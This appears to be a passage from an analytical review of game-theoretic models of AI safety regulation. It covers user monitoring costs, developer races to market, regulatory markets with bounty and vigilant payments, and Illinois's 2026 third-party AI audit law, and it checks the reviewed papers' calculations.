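The table shows the five user strategies and their average payoffs per round with the paper's usual values (b_U = 4 and ε = −0.2). Users who trust or distrust after three rounds go on to check with probability 1/4.

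| User strategy | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat: check every round, adopt if the last round was safe | 4 − m | −0.08 − m |
| Trust after three safe rounds | 4 − 0.475m | −0.08 − m |
| Distrust after three unsafe rounds | 4 − m | −0.08 − 0.475m |

With an unsafe developer, a user who plays tit-for-tat does 0.72 better per round than one who adopts blindly, because the tit-for-tat user adopts only once in ten rounds. At m = 1, checking every round leaves the user worse off than blind adoption, even if every developer is unsafe.

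Bashir and colleagues studied the game in three ways, and in all of them costlier checks led to worse results:

- In the replicator dynamics, developers became safe when m was low. At 0.5, safe and unsafe development alternated, and at 1 the populations moved towards unsafe development and refusal.
- In finite populations, the two strategies with a three-round threshold were dominant only for m up to about 0.2. Including them raised adoption at every value of m, though adoption still fell as m rose.
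- In Q-learning, each agent learns from its own experience, usually choosing the strategy that has paid best so far and occasionally a random one. Safe development held up better here, but in the standard setting it had disappeared by m = 2. When agents chose at random a tenth of the time, 56 per cent of developers were still safe at that cost.

The last result is probably due in part to the random choices themselves. Three of the five strategies involve checking, so these choices alone keep at least 6 per cent of users checking at any time, however much it costs.

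In the reported replicator results, "distrust after three unsafe rounds" became the most common strategy at low m, which is hard to reconcile with the payoffs. When most developers are safe, users with that strategy lose m from their payoff every round, while those who trust after three safe rounds lose less than half as much and should overtake them.

### Is vigilance necessary?

Bashir and colleagues call it "essential" for users to keep some distrust of AI systems and the companies that make them, but their own stability analysis does not support this as a general claim. In their model, a population in which every user adopts without checking and every developer is safe is stable whenever u exceeds c_P, whatever the monitoring cost. If the penalty is large enough and certain, a developer gains nothing by becoming unsafe, even if no one is watching.

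Vigilance matters in the replicator and Q-learning runs because all of them set the penalty at 0.1, which is less than the 0.5 cost of safety. With blind adopters, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round and a safe one 3.5. With users who check, the unsafe developer makes one sale in ten rounds and averages 0.39. If nobody refuses outright, safe development earns more once about 11 per cent of users check. A small minority of vigilant users can therefore protect everyone else, but each of them could save the cost of checking by adopting blindly.

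Bashir and colleagues rule out a lasting mix of blind adopters and users who trust after three safe rounds. This appears to be an algebraic error, because the payoffs allow such a mix when ε is negative. At m = 0.1, the two groups balance when about 11 per cent of users check and 93 per cent of developers are safe.

When the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and unsafe AI does net harm, two outcomes are stable: developers make safe AI and everyone adopts it, or they make unsafe AI and no one does. Checking then affects which outcome the populations reach. The paper similarly concludes that trust strategies do not change which long-run outcomes are possible. The case for cheap monitoring is therefore strongest where penalties are weak or the market has not yet settled.

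The model also leaves out the developer that a trusting user has most reason to fear, one that behaves well for three rounds, wins the user's trust and then exploits it. Every developer in the model is either always safe or always unsafe. With the payoffs above, a developer that cheats a trusting user once saves 0.5 and pays a penalty of 0.1. If the user notices, the developer loses 4, because it misses the next sale while paying for safety to win the user back. Except in the last round, when there is no next sale to lose, cheating is profitable only if the user checks less than one time in ten. The paper fixes the rate at one in four, which is enough to deter cheating before the last round. But users in the model cannot change that rate, and if they could, each would gain by lowering it as long as developers behaved well.

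## Do the models fit the AI industry, and what do rival models add?

The group's finite-population models always have 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, matched at random. No company enters the market, grows or goes bankrupt, and the payoffs never change. The real market for the most advanced AI has only a handful of developers. Illinois's AI safety law of 2026, for instance, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them. Within a jurisdiction, a developer often faces the same regulator year after year, and users who dislike one product can buy another.

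### Five developers instead of a hundred

Under the weak selection that Alalawi and colleagues chose, the size of the population matters a great deal. If one strategy always earns Δ more than another, a population of N members spends

e^(βΔ(N − 1))

times as long in the better-paid state as in the other. With 100 unchecked developers, this is the ratio of 141 from the earlier example. With five, the ratio is 1.2, which means they are unsafe about 55 per cent of the time instead of 99.

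The main result for conditional trust also weakens when there are few developers and regulators. With the low enforcement cost, no reward and ε at 0.2, populations of 100 spend nearly all their time in the good state. With 100 users but only five developers and five regulators, the share of time spent there falls to about 45 per cent.

Stronger selection could offset the small number of developers. Five developers would behave like 100 if β were about 25 times as high, and a large company may well compare its options more carefully than weak selection implies. But then the calculated shares depend on a value of β that the group chose rather than measured. The conditions u > c_P and b_R > c_R are more reliable, because they determine which strategy earns more in a population of any size.

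The assumption that "regulators copy more successful regulators" is even harder to interpret when a jurisdiction has only one regulator. Jurisdictions do copy each other. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) shows that Illinois largely followed California and New York. It adopted their revenue threshold, New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and California's definition of catastrophic risk. But New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, so Illinois cannot have copied it for its success, as regulators in the model do.

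A long-run share of time also doesn't predict how many years a population will take to leave non-adoption. Populations leave only when conditional trust spreads by luck. When it reaches all 100 users, the spread takes an average of 19,800 comparisons between users. That is about six and a half months if each user makes one comparison a day, and more than 16 years if each makes one a month. Conditional trust usually dies out before then, and the wait until it reappears depends on how often users experiment, which the model sets close to zero.

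Letting users choose between suppliers would change the payoffs. Users in the model accept unsafe AI worth 0.8 because their only alternative is to go without. If a safe competitor were available, they could earn 4 by switching, which would give them a reason to stay discerning, provided they could tell the two products apart. Companies can also choose where to operate, and may move to places with lighter rules. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that they left out both kinds of choice. They suggest modelling regulatory blocs as loosely connected islands, with developers moving between them and regulators imitating the more successful blocs.

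The group defends imitation mainly on the grounds that it requires less rationality than classical game theory. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, add that companies do not know what new AI capabilities are worth and regulators do not know how hard they are to evaluate, so both will probably experiment and copy whoever does well. They concede in a footnote that large companies may plan further ahead and imitate less. Bashir and colleagues avoid the problem by using Q-learning, but their model represents regulators only as a penalty. They list this among their limitations, along with the uniform, randomly mixed populations and the missing market structure. Buscemi and colleagues call the three-player model "rather simplistic". The objections to these papers come from such stated limits, related theory and direct calculation, not from published criticism by outside researchers.

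### The missing race

Alalawi and colleagues describe unsafe developers as breaking the rules in a race to the market, but the model's payoffs include no race. The share of safe developers, y, does not appear in a developer's gain from building safely, −c_P + uxz. A developer cannot win users by releasing a product earlier. Other developers matter only through their effect on what users and regulators do. Alalawi and colleagues write that the model does not "fully capture" race dynamics, which understates the gap.

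In a race, a company that spends money on safety also risks losing the market to a competitor because of the delay. The size of that risk depends on what the competitor does.

### How information makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Cutting safety therefore raises a team's chance of winning but makes winning worth less. Teams also have a level of enmity, e. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

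If the n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. More teams and more enmity raise the risk. A high μ lowers it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The formulas for μ = 2 and e = 1 give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
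| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leading team can act safely if it is far ahead, but it takes large risks if the runner-up is close. With two teams, this information alone raises the risk from zero to 42 per cent. With five, competition already makes the race dangerous, and the information adds little to the risk.

The race model is compatible with the advice of Krellner and his co-authors to publish more about safety and regulation. The danger in that model comes from competitors knowing how capable each other's systems are, whereas users need to know whether a developer follows the rules. But an evaluation of an advanced AI system can reveal both its capabilities and its developer's compliance, so governments that require publication have to decide which results to include.

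### When regulation helps in a race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) studies how the length of a race affects the need for regulation. Two companies develop AI over W rounds. They share a benefit b in each round, and the first to finish wins a prize B. A safe company pays a cost c per round, while an unsafe one moves s times as fast but loses everything with probability p_r.

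In a short race the prize outweighs everything else. If both companies are safe, each earns an average of B/(2W) per round. If both are unsafe, they finish sooner and earn s times as much, but only with probability 1 − p_r. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe when

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe company that competes with a safe one wins the whole prize, so safety spreads by imitation only when

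p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where companies choose unsafe development although they would all earn more by being safe. Regulation helps in this zone, but above 78 per cent companies are safe anyway, and below 33 per cent regulation would slow down development that benefits them as a group. With more than two competitors the dilemma zone grows, because it becomes more likely that at least one is unsafe.

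The three-population model leaves out the gain from getting ahead in a race, which can be much larger than the direct cost of safety. With a prize worth 100 per round, a setback risk of 60 per cent, a shared benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1 and no detection of unsafe companies, a company earns about 10 more per round by being unsafe if its competitor is safe, and about 30 more if its competitor is unsafe. A penalty slightly above the direct cost of 1 would not deter the company in either case. The condition u > c_P applies to a race only if c_P includes the expected loss from falling behind.

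In a very long race, the prize hardly matters and detection becomes more important than speed. Suppose a regulator detects half of all unsafe rounds and the company earns nothing in the detected ones. By the paper's formulas, safety then spreads whatever the setback risk. But when that risk is below a third, companies would earn more if they were all unsafe, and Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking should be encouraged in such cases.

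That conclusion depends on whose welfare they count, because they average only the developers' payoffs and leave out users and bystanders. Bova and colleagues use the same race model and suppose, as an illustration, that large language models carry an average disaster risk of 50 per cent and an average speed advantage (s) of four. That risk is below the threshold 1 − 1/s, which is 75 per cent, so regulation appears to do mainly harm. When they add harm to outsiders equal to a fifth of society's benefit from getting AI sooner, the case for regulation becomes much stronger.

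Race models thus leave out users, and the three-population model leaves out competitors. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the effect of users' trust on risky races as a question for future research. It also points out that most models assume a single winner, although several AI systems may coexist and laboratories may cooperate on safety tests.

### How people behave in a race

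Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Both also co-wrote the first three-population paper, so the experiment is not independent evidence. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised their risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

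The researchers had registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later, exploratory analyses of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's last move. In the fullest regression, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 per cent.

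The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had been safe, those further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant only when the regression included first-round choices (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without them). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the coefficients suggest a slight effect in the opposite direction. Still, players responded strongly to their opponents, which is a reason to doubt a model in which developers ignore each other.

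Language models may be poor stand-ins for people here. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had them play the same race, with two companies and with more than two, and reports in its subtitle that they showed "extreme policies".

### Paying regulators to keep watch

In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets for AI. Governments would set safety targets and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. Competition could lead these regulators to find better ways of detecting unsafe AI, or to spend less on detection. Bova and colleagues studied how a government should pay the regulators.

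Their model has 50 regulators and 50 companies. A high-quality regulator spends 1 more than a low-quality one and detects an unsafe company with a probability of 60 per cent. A low-quality regulator detects nothing. Companies see which kind they have before they act, so they can be safe only when the regulator is good. Under a bounty scheme, the government pays regulators for catching unsafe companies. Under a vigilant scheme, it pays every regulator but takes the money back from those that miss an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn:

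| Companies are | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row contains the main argument. A good regulator deters its companies, so it has nobody to catch and collects no bounty, while a vigilant payment covers the regulator's costs. This holds for a bounty of any size. The simulations are less convincing because they use a bounty of 1.2. A regulator with a 60 per cent detection rate can expect to collect only 0.72, so good regulation would lose money even if every company were unsafe.

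The reward b_fo in the three-population model is also a bounty. It leads to the enforcement cycle because developers in that model cannot see in advance how strict a regulator is, so strict regulators catch some of them. When companies can see how strict a regulator is and adapt, enforcement may never start.

Vigilant payments also have a weakness, shown in the first row. If companies are always safe, a lax regulator keeps the full 1.2, so regulators become complacent and unsafe development can return. Conditional trust avoids this if users can observe laxity itself. The vigilant scheme needs a government that can discover the violations its regulators missed.

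Bova and colleagues also warn that a reputation system can turn into a hidden bounty if regulators earn trust by reporting violations. Conditional trust would create such a bounty if users judged regulators by the number of fines they imposed.

The paper compares the market with direct government regulation at the same detection rate. Only government regulation eliminated unsafe development throughout the dilemma zone, but the market still scored better overall. This was because private regulators stopped investing where they could not deter companies, and so slowed less of the risky development that the model counts as beneficial. The comparison therefore depends on the same narrow measure of welfare as the race model.

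### Who chooses the auditor in Illinois?

Illinois has introduced one element of a regulatory market. SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain any deviations. As Levi and colleagues describe, the developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

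Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result. Auditors must be competent and follow accepted auditing standards, but CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* notes that the law creates no licence, no register and no board to discipline those who do poor work. Clark and Hadfield's private regulators, by contrast, would need a government licence.

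An auditor's fee under this law resembles a flat payment in Bova and colleagues' model. Careful and careless regulators both receive that payment, so it favours those that save on detection. The ban on fees that depend on the result prevents a developer from paying for a favourable report directly, but not from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators who are likely to judge them favourably, though they add that some may pay extra for a prestigious one. The state could turn the fee into a vigilant payment by making auditors repay it when investigators later find a violation the auditors should have caught.

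The audits do not reproduce conditional trust either. Auditors earn their fees whether or not users adopt the developer's AI. The state agency can charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, but Levi and colleagues describe no link between that charge and adoption. Published reports could still help business customers compare developers and auditors, if the redacted versions contain enough detail. The first audits are not due until 2028, so there is no evidence yet on whether developers will prefer lenient or respected auditors.
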